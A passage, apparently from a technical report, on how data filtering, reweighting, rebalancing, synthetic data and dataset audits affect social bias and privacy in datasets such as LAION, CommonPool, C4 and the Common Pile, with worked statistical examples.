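| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often, while both quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often and had a much larger effect. If a developer applied the blocklist and then the Wikipedia classifier, and the two filters acted independently, about 84% of mentions of Western women and 83% of mentions of Western men would remain. These similar percentages would not show the change in which women are mentioned. Among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A developer may want to remove such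 text, and the remaining mentions of women might even be less stereotyped.

These figures cover only people well known enough to have an entry in a public database. They don't measure how often filters remove text by women or text about ordinary people.

### Which pictures does CLIP keep?

Hong and colleagues reran DataComp's CLIP filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs. Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those mentioning other identities, although CLIP's training included no instruction to avoid the subject.

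The team also used face-recognition software to guess the age and gender of people in about 11,000 pictures with one visible face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of the pictures of women, which were already less common. But among people who looked under 20, girls and young women were both more common and more likely to pass the filter.

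For race, the team grouped the faces by how CLIP represents them. The group that CLIP associated with Asian people passed the filter least often, and the group it associated with Black people passed most often, ahead of the Latino and White groups. Most of the pictures showed White people both before and after filtering.

Hong and colleagues relied on software to guess everyone's age, gender and race, and such software can make more mistakes with some groups than others. They also note that a group's pictures might pass the filter more often because they come from websites with better captions. In that case, CLIP could correctly select the more accurate captions and still leave another group with fewer pictures.

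### Do newer text filters repeat the problem?

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters, including recent ones that use language models to rate quality. They ran each filter on equal numbers of web documents that software had labelled as African American Language and as the mainstream English of White Americans. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text. The experiment did not count how many documents each filter would drop at the cutoff a developer would use, so it shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

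The team also estimated how much African American Language there is in recent open datasets. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline. In FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages, the share was only 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000. Part of that drop is probably unavoidable, since social media posts and song lyrics rarely count as educational. But a model trained only on such pages would have little chance to learn the way many Black Americans write and speak.

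A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined four filters for offensive text. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. Because these percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how much of all text about each group the blocklist would remove.

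The filters also gave different results. A hate-speech word list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than others, because it doesn't include many of the relevant words. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while the toxicity classifier from Dolma flagged 8.1%. The 99.3% rate may mean that most of these sentences came from a narrow set of pages, perhaps sexual advertisements, rather than from ordinary writing about Central America.

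Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier had flagged one that described how doctors examine warts. The students agreed with each other only moderately beyond chance, and the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them. So the 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often these filters are wrong in normal use.

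Stranisci and colleagues also found that the filters missed a lot. They ran three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content, on about 257,000 sentences that all four filters had let through. One marked 2,948 of these as toxic or harmful to a group, and another flagged many for including private information, which the filters don't check for.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much commercial models show these effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about how they filter. They found no mention of filtering out harmful text in the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had since said they filter for harmful content, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how much.

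### Can it help to keep some toxic text?

If filters can't remove a harmful tendency completely, a developer could leave some of the offensive text in and correct the model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of about one billion parameters. They trained each model on the same amount of text from C4 and added between 0% and 25% from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

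Their reasoning starts from the idea that toxicity, like race and gender in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, can correspond to a direction in the model's activations. If that direction overlaps with the direction for something useful, reducing one also damages the other. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for idea $i$, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature overlapped less with others as the team added more data about it. The billion-parameter models are too complex to measure in the same way. But after training with 4chan text, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's internal activity slightly more accurately.

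The table shows how toxic the models' outputs were, on a scale from 0 to 100, for ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The fine-tuning used examples of good answers, and the preference training used pairs of answers in which one was better.

| Correction | Clean data | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
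| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With every correction it was less toxic than the clean model, though fine-tuning made only a small difference. Weak steering looks like the best compromise, since it barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but harmed those predictions considerably more.

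Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and helped less above that. This proportion may not suit other developers' models. C4 already excluded most offensive pages, so a less carefully filtered dataset might contain enough toxic text without any additions. The best proportion could also be quite different for a model hundreds of times larger.

Open models carry a further risk because anyone who downloads one can turn the steering off, which leaves them with a more toxic model than one trained on clean data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that keeping bad data is the wrong approach for dangerous knowledge, where the aim is for the model never to learn it.

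The evidence on stereotypes is only indirect. Li and colleagues used an automatic service to score how toxic the outputs were, and a polite sentence that assumes every nurse is a woman would probably score close to zero. Their experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on more examples of such assumptions would be easier to correct.

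## Can rebalanced, smaller or synthetic datasets avoid the bias?

Filters check items one at a time, so they can leave a dataset's proportions as skewed as before. To change the proportions, a developer can rebalance the data, deliberately assemble a smaller dataset, or train on synthetic data, meaning text or pictures that another model produced. In experiments, rebalancing has reduced gender bias but not removed it. Smaller and synthetic datasets can still have the skews of the people or models that made them.

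### How reweighting works

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence on a model than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the usual weight for a member of group $g$ with outcome $y$ as

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the examples, $P(y)$ is the outcome's share, and $P(g,y)$ is the share with both. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is.

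The employer in the earlier postcode example had records of 500 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and had hired 40% of group A and 20% of group B. The weights are:

| | Applicants | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Group A, rejected | 300 | 350 | 1.17 |
| Group B, hired | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| Group B, rejected | 400 | 350 | 0.88 |

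With these weights, both groups have a hiring rate of 30%, and the postcode model gives both postcodes the same score. In the first postcode, the 180 hired applicants from group A and 10 from group B now count as 180 × 0.75 + 10 × 1.5 = 150 people out of a weighted total of 500, so its score falls from 38% to 30%. The second postcode's score rises from 22% to 30%. The employer needs to know the group of every past applicant to calculate the weights, but not the group of later applicants.

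The gap disappears completely only because the employer had hired at the same rate in both postcodes within each group, which is rarely the case in real records.

### When the groups really differ

Reweighting makes sense for this employer because the applicants were equally qualified. Ionescu and colleagues used 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people each to test what happens when the difference between groups is real. In one setting, a minority group made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition the model was supposed to detect, compared with 10% of the majority.

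Before reweighting, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of cases in the minority group and about 41% in the majority. Reweighting narrowed this gap from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more minority cases. The minority's miss rate rose to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have seen a clear improvement.

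The minority pays more because reweighting pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, the shift is

$$\text{logit}\,P(y)-\text{logit}\,P(y\mid g),\qquad \text{logit}\,p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The overall rate here is 10.7%, much closer to the majority's 10% than to the minority's 13.5%. The minority's shift is −0.26, which cuts its predicted odds by about 23%. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its shift was only −0.07.

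The same weights could help if the records were wrong. If doctors screen a minority less often, its recorded rate may be too low, and reweighting would raise the predicted risk. A hospital therefore has to know whether a difference in its data is real before it can tell whether reweighting will help. Ionescu and colleagues got similar results with six types of model, but they did not use real data or test models that lack group membership as an input.

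### Balanced attributes, unbalanced combinations

A dataset can be balanced by gender and by race but not by the two together. Suppose it has 400 pictures of nurses:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| White | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Half the nurses are women and half are Black, but only 20 are Black women. A model could learn from these pictures that Black nurses are usually men. Checking the model one attribute at a time might not reveal the problem. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes that a model can have equal accuracy rates on each attribute separately and still perform badly for a small group with a particular combination of attributes.

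With four cells, a developer can simply balance the combinations. But the number of cells multiplies with each new attribute. Sarridis and colleagues write it as

$$K=|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot\prod_{m=1}^{M}|A_m|$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels and $|A_m|$ is the number of values that attribute $m$ can take. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 groups. Combining these with the 2,261 words for kinds of people that Girrbach and colleagues studied would give 5.7 million cells. Even if all 200 million people they labelled in LAION-400M were spread evenly, each cell would have about 35.

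Real data is much less even, so many cells would be empty, and reweighting cannot correct for a cell with no examples. A cell with three people where balance requires 300 would get a weight of 100, and the model would learn whatever is peculiar about those three. Ceccon and colleagues found that leaving people out often did little harm in small datasets, but a developer with an empty cell would have no examples to check whether that was true for the people missing from it.

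### Balancing data for CLIP

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested rebalancing at a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google dataset. They aimed for data with equal numbers of men and women and no link between gender and occupation.

Their algorithm gives each pair a chance $q$ of staying in the dataset. For each occupation, it looks for values that satisfy

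$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\big]\Big|\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In a simple case, $s$ is 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man, $\pi$ is the target share of women, and $y$ is 1 if the occupation appears. With 800 pictures of female nurses, 200 of male nurses and a target of one half, each woman adds 0.5 and each man subtracts 0.5, which leaves a surplus of 300. Keeping only a quarter of the women's pictures brings it to zero. Across the whole dataset, the team had to remove only about 10% of the pairs.

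The team also tried breaking the link between gender and a list of proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", because these could still connect gender with occupation indirectly.

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias that the team measured. The models showed less bias toward "man" over "woman" on random pictures, and adding proxies reduced this bias further. But adding proxies made balancing less effective at reducing links between gender and occupation. The team thinks this is because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

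Balancing the data for just the last 10% of training greatly reduced the general preference for one gender, but the links between gender and occupation weakened only gradually as more of the training used balanced data. This is a reason to doubt Ramos and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning makes pretraining bias largely irrelevant, although their fine-tuning was for a different task.

The balanced models were better at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. Balancing had removed mainly pictures of people, which are rare in the classification tests but common in the matching tests. The decline in matching disappeared in a final experiment with SigLIP, a newer design similar to CLIP, trained on ten billion examples from better-filtered data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and every other quality score also rose slightly.

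To measure bias in SigLIP, the team showed it a randomly chosen man and woman and had it choose which was the nurse, for example. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, for any occupation between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

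A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 means about 65%. So most of the bias remained, even though the team balanced gender and occupation in the training data as far as its labels allowed. Indirect associations probably explain some of the remaining bias, and wrong labels could explain more. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but not enough by itself.

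### Balancing text by swapping words

A developer can also balance text by adding sentences. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small language models on about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, so they would add "he is a nurse" to match "she is a nurse". This made the dataset 59% larger.

The resulting models were less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences to ones that contradicted the stereotype. Duplicating random sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. Bias fell further and performance improved slightly when the team used another language model to randomly change references to race and gender throughout the text.

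This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, because the team changed the data and retrained the model. But the models were too small to test on realistic tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot trained this way would treat job applicants more equally.

### Wrong and missing labels

Every method so far depends on knowing which group each example belongs to. At web scale, software has to infer the group, and its mistakes limit how well balancing can work. Suppose a classifier identifies gender correctly 95% of the time for both women and men. Among 800 female and 200 male nurses, it labels 770 as women and 230 as men. If the developer keeps 230 people with each label, the labels are perfectly balanced, but about 58% of the people are women.

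An image and its caption can also produce conflicting labels. In one of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' examples, the caption describes "a male doctor", but the image classifier labels the person as a woman. The team kept both labels and balanced every combination of them, without settling which label is right.

Race is even harder to balance because people often disagree about how to label the same face, so a dataset that looks balanced to one person could look skewed to another. Labelling millions of strangers by race or religion also creates a sensitive database that someone could misuse.

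*Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method by Lahoti and colleagues that needs no such labels and learns the weights through adversarial training. A second model is trained to find the kinds of examples the first model gets wrong and give them more weight. This could help a group for which the first model makes many mistakes. It is less promising for stereotypes, because a model that always predicts that a nurse is a woman will usually be right.

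### Are smaller or openly licensed datasets less biased?

People could, in principle, read and check all of a small enough dataset. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about three working years to read the 100 million words that Trhlik and colleagues used. The sources, which include speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, sound carefully chosen.

The small dataset was still more skewed in some ways than a dataset about 30 times larger that the team built to resemble the training data of BERT, a 2018 language model. Words for men were twice as common as words for women in the small dataset, and 1.4 times as common in the large one. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.1% of the small dataset's sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% of the large one's.

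The best models trained on the small dataset matched BERT on the team's tests, which mostly covered grammar. They are far less capable than current chatbots, so a developer who limits a dataset to what people can read gives up most of what makes large models useful.

Openly licensed datasets are much larger. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. This is roughly two trillion tokens, well within the usual range for training a language model. Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, and these performed about as well as the same-sized models from Meta's first two Llama generations, which took similar computing power to train. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that using only openly licensed text need not ruin performance, but not that such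 text could support today's best models.

The Common Pile is also far too large to read. If it were all English prose, one person would need about 44,000 working years.

Permission reduces the legal risk of copying, and good documentation makes skews easier to find, but neither changes who appears in the text. Using only permitted text could also add skews. Books enter the public domain mainly when their copyright expires. In the United States, this currently covers books published in 1930 or earlier, many of which reflect the attitudes of their time towards women and colonised peoples. Open licences are common on Wikipedia and in scientific publishing, whose contributors are not representative of the public. A developer would have to measure these effects to know whether they outweigh the benefit of leaving out abusive websites.

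Deliberately balanced image datasets are often tiny. *IndicFairFace* (2026) has 7,200 images of Indian faces, divided equally by gender and state. CLIP's training data was more than 55,000 times larger. A set of this size is useful for testing a model or correcting a particular bias, but it could not replace the web data.

### How human selection changed ImageNet

Human selection can introduce a skew that the web did not have. The pictures in ImageNet came from search engines, and paid workers then confirmed what each one showed. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) tested what would have happened if ImageNet's makers had chosen pictures by caption alone.

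They searched LAION-400M for captions that included the name of an ImageNet category and found 21 million matches. They then kept only captions that were close in meaning to the category's definition. This step removed captions in which "puma", for example, meant the shoe brand rather than the animal. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 categories.

Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet. In nearly two thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures resembled each other significantly less than ImageNet's did. They were not obviously harder to recognise, since CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2% between the two datasets.

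Shirali and Hardt argue that the difference arose because ImageNet's workers saw the pictures. A caption such as "my dog at the beach" contains little information about how the dog looks, so choosing pictures by caption keeps most of the variety. Someone who sees the picture can reject a dog that is half hidden or an unusual breed.

Later versions of ImageNet's test set support this explanation. In one version, an average of 73% of workers had agreed that a picture belonged in its category. In another, 93% had, and the pictures were more alike. Shirali and Hardt also searched LAION-400M for pictures whose captions closely matched those of ImageNet's pictures. The results were significantly more varied than ImageNet's pictures in almost 70% of categories.

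The study did not measure social bias, but the same process could affect pictures of people. If some workers hesitate over whether a man in scrubs is a nurse, a rule that requires strong agreement will remove more men than women from the nurse category. Choosing images by caption avoids this problem but keeps the web's associations. LAIONet still involves some selection by image, because LAION had already used CLIP to filter pictures by how well they matched their captions.

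### Data written by another model

Synthetic data seems to let developers control proportions. A developer can ask a language model for 500 stories about male nurses and 500 about female ones. The numbers will be equal, but the model also determines what happens in the stories. If the women comfort patients and the men give orders, the data contains a stereotype that counting men and women would not reveal.

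In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such biases pass from one model to another. They fine-tuned language models on mixtures of real and model-written data, varying the amount of bias. The inherited bias harmed performance on classification and writing tasks directly related to it. None of the three remedies they tried was a general solution, because how well each worked depended on the task and the type of bias.

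Trhlik and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, rewrite the toxic sentences in their dataset while keeping the meaning. Bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text included Llama's own biases. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias much more but slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have this effect on bias. So removing toxic text can reduce stereotypes in a small model, even though quality and toxicity filters have not done so reliably in web-scale data.

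The more successful experiments with swapped words also used synthetic text, but in those, software changed only the references to gender or race in a sentence. A model that writes whole documents has many more chances to add associations that nobody requested.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A bias might even pass through data that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but the second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They call this subliminal learning.

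Cloud and colleagues observed the effect when both models shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. They found it reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it with Gemma 3 4B.

The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other training methods would carry less risk. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT models.

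A model's preference for cats is much easier to detect than a slight preference for some loan applicants. These experiments show that searching synthetic data for offensive words or skewed counts may miss biases when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related one, but they don't show how often social biases pass between models this way.

### What each option needs

Rebalancing requires reliable labels for every group and association that the developer wants to change, and enough examples of each combination. It also works best from the start of training, so experiments take a lot of computing time. Trhlik and colleagues say pretraining even a simple BERT-style model takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 30 for their smaller model. Small models can help developers choose which methods to try, but those methods still need to be tested on a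 large model.

Assembling a dataset deliberately requires either money or accepting a less capable model. If commissioning each picture with its caption cost only $1, replacing LAION-400M would cost $400 million. The buyer would also need selection rules that don't favour the most typical examples.

Developers need to generate synthetic data with a model whose biases they have already measured. Using a source model whose base model differs from that of the model being trained should reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but not the risk of copying stereotypes visible in the text.

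All three also require someone to know which bias to look for. A developer could balance men and women across every occupation and still leave religious bias in the data. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a trait few developers would think to balance.

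## How is a very large dataset audited?

A dataset audit is a systematic examination of a dataset's contents. Auditors start with a question they can answer by counting, such as "What share of the captions insult people because of their race?", and define what counts as an insult. "Is this dataset racist?" is too vague to answer this way. They then obtain the data, or as much of it as they can store. They can estimate how common something is from a random sample. Searching for particular words or pictures finds rare material much faster, but it doesn't show how rare that material is.

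Even a sample can have millions of items, so a classifier usually labels them first and people check a portion of its labels. Auditors use those checks to estimate prevalence, the share of all items that have a given property. They also need a baseline, such as another dataset or a random selection of items, to tell whether the figure is unusual. They have to publish their evidence without exposing the people in it or recirculating abusive material.

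### How many items do auditors need?

If a share $p$ of items has some property, the chance that $n$ random items include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If one item in a million is harmful, auditors need to check about three million random items to be fairly sure of seeing one. Similarly, someone who reads 3,000 random captions from LAION-5B and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the rate of bad captions is below about one in 1,000. The full dataset could still contain nearly six million of them.

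Measuring how often a type of material appears in a dataset takes far more data than finding one example of it. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a tenth of its true value, auditors need about $384/p$ items, or 384 million when the rate is one in a million. Auditors who study very rare material therefore often search for it and report a minimum count.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of items with the property that it flags. Its specificity is the share of items without the property that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags in total is

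$$\text{observed}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true})$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

This correction dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled set.

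Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of a dataset as having some property. The true share is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.3%. In 100,000 items, about 1,270 have the property and the classifier flags about 1,010 of them, but it also flags about 990 items that don't have it.

Corrections can be much larger than this. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police incident logs. The estimate fell to 5.0% after the researchers used human checks to correct for the model's errors.

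The formula gives unreliable estimates when the classifier is poor. If sensitivity is 30% and specificity 75%, the denominator is only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share changes the estimated true rate by 20 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automatic checks on AI agents, warns that a near-zero flag rate from a classifier with low sensitivity is little evidence of the true rate.

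When a classifier searches for rare material, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can be too high. If only 0.1% of items break a rule, about half of the classifier's detections will be false at that rate, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, auditors would have to check about 3,000 harmless items by hand and find no false alarms. Those items should come from the same sample as the rest of the audit, because a classifier that does well on news articles may do badly on image captions.

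### The 2021 search of LAION-400M

LAION released LAION-400M with a search page that returned the pictures CLIP rated as closest to a typed phrase. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) used this page to look for misogyny and stereotypes. Searches for everyday words such as "aunty", "mummy", "Asian", "Nigerian" and "Latina" returned pornographic pictures, and some results showed rape. The researchers also tried words such as "beautiful", "CEO" and "terrorist". They describe the results as sexualising women and reflecting an Anglo-centric view of the world.

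These searches showed that the pictures were in the dataset, but not that they were typical of pictures with those words. CLIP ranked the results and is itself biased, so it might have returned pornographic pictures of Latina women ahead of thousands of ordinary ones. To check this, the researchers downloaded the captions and image addresses for all 414 million pairs. They found every pair whose caption contained one of three words, then counted how many also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot" in the caption or address. The last column of the table shows how many of those pairs LAION had automatically labelled as unlikely to be unsafe.

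| Word in caption | Captions | With a listed term | Of these, rated "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |

The search page was therefore probably not the only cause, but the percentages are rough. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe describe the check as a simple test of whether a term was present. If it also matched parts of words, "hot" would have counted every caption or address containing "photo". Their table also has no baseline, such as the same check run on random captions or on captions with the word "man", so it's unclear whether 34% is unusually high. The last column can't show how often LAION's labels were wrong, since some of the pictures may have been harmless.

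The researchers blurred the offensive pictures by hand and moved them to an appendix behind a blank page, so readers could choose not to look. They also found harmless pictures with abusive captions, which a filter that checks only the picture would miss.

### Did the larger LAION dataset have more hateful text?

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They randomly sampled 100,000 captions from each file in each dataset, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They left out the images, partly because they could not afford the computing to download and examine them all.

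The open-source classifier pysentimiento, trained to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The share of captions with at least one score above 0.5 was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

The abstract describes this as an increase of nearly 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341%). Comparing the two central estimates gives an increase of about 15%, or 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000.

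The share of captions counted as hateful depends heavily on the cutoff. At the loosest cutoffs the team plotted, the classifier labeled about 0.6% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.7% in the larger one as hateful, roughly twice the shares at a cutoff of 0.5. But the larger dataset had the higher share at every cutoff.

The result could still depend on the classifier. One of the team's examples of a hateful caption, with a score of 0.90, is a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Readers would disagree about whether that is hateful or hostile political comment. The team used only this classifier and asks others to test whether the result holds with different ones.

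The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for classifier errors, which could matter more. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless captions in both datasets. The corrected shares are then about 0.12% and 0.18%, an increase of 47%. But if the rate of wrong flags is 0.246% only in the larger dataset, the true shares are the same. That difference is one extra wrong flag in about 2,200 harmless captions, and a slightly different mix of captions in the larger dataset could cause it. Only hand-labelled captions from both datasets could rule this out.

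Even if the increase in hateful text is real, the dataset's larger size may not have caused it. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues suggest that LAION's makers may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl as they expanded the dataset, and note that LAION also lowered the CLIP cutoff. A larger dataset built with the original rules might not have shown the same increase.

The comparison is stronger evidence that one dataset's audit results may not apply to another. Scaling up the results for LAION-400M would have predicted at most 7.1 million flagged pairs in LAION-2B-en, but sampling that dataset directly gave an estimate of at least 7.9 million. After the team removed pictures rated unsafe, the classifier still rated 0.24% of the remaining captions as hateful.

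### Personal information in CommonPool

DataComp's CommonPool, released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Its makers tried to protect people's privacy by using software to detect faces, which the download program blurs by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tested how well this had worked. In April 2025 they downloaded DataComp's version for small experiments, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the full dataset.

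Software read the text in the pictures, and a detection tool searched this text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. The tool often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the team treated its results as leads to check by hand. They confirmed that the dataset contained pictures of credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

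The search for résumés shows how much checking reduced the count. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés, cover letters and similar documents, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded. The team removed images that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news story on at least three details, such as job title and university.

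The sample was one thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 résumés in it scale up to about 168,000 in the full dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Scaling up the keyword results would have given almost 3.8 million. But the strict test also excluded real people who had private profiles or no profile, and the search missed résumés without the chosen English words. Hong and colleagues therefore present 136,000 as a minimum.

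The researchers tested the blurring by running a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's detector had found none. People checked all of these and confirmed 854 human faces; the rest were drawings or mistakes. This implies that the blurring missed faces in 100 to 119 million pictures across the full dataset. That is a minimum, because both detectors may have missed some faces. Most of the missed faces were very small and many were hard to recognise, but some were clear.

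This audit was about privacy rather than stereotypes, but its results may also be relevant to bias. Pictures in which the detector missed faces were darker on average than those in which it found them. The team notes that face detectors are known to work less well for some skin tones, so the blurring may have protected some groups less than others. They didn't test this directly, and poor lighting could also explain the difference.

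The team had to report its findings without exposing anyone. It kept the pictures on a secure server, published mostly totals and hid the faces in its examples. It also reworded the captions and added false details, then checked that searching for the altered text did not lead back to the original.

### Searching text datasets

Searching a very large text dataset requires an index, like the one at the back of a book, because scanning trillions of words for every query would take too long. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents WIMBD, a set of tools that search and count text in very large datasets, and applies them to ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes.

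An audit's results can depend heavily on its method. In C4, a search for listed offensive terms marked 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a classifier marked 5.75%. C4's makers had already used a word blocklist to remove documents, so a second word list was bound to find little. The classifier can recognise abuse that contains no listed words, but it makes mistakes, and a single flagged sentence was enough for a whole document to count as toxic. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much of C4 a reader would find toxic.

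Hand checks greatly changed other figures. In LAION-2B-en, the search pattern for phone numbers matched 14.7 million strings, but only 7% of the matches checked by hand were real phone numbers. Many of the rest were probably product codes and other strings of digits. Elazar and colleagues therefore estimated that about one million of the matches were real. They did not estimate how many phone numbers the pattern had missed.

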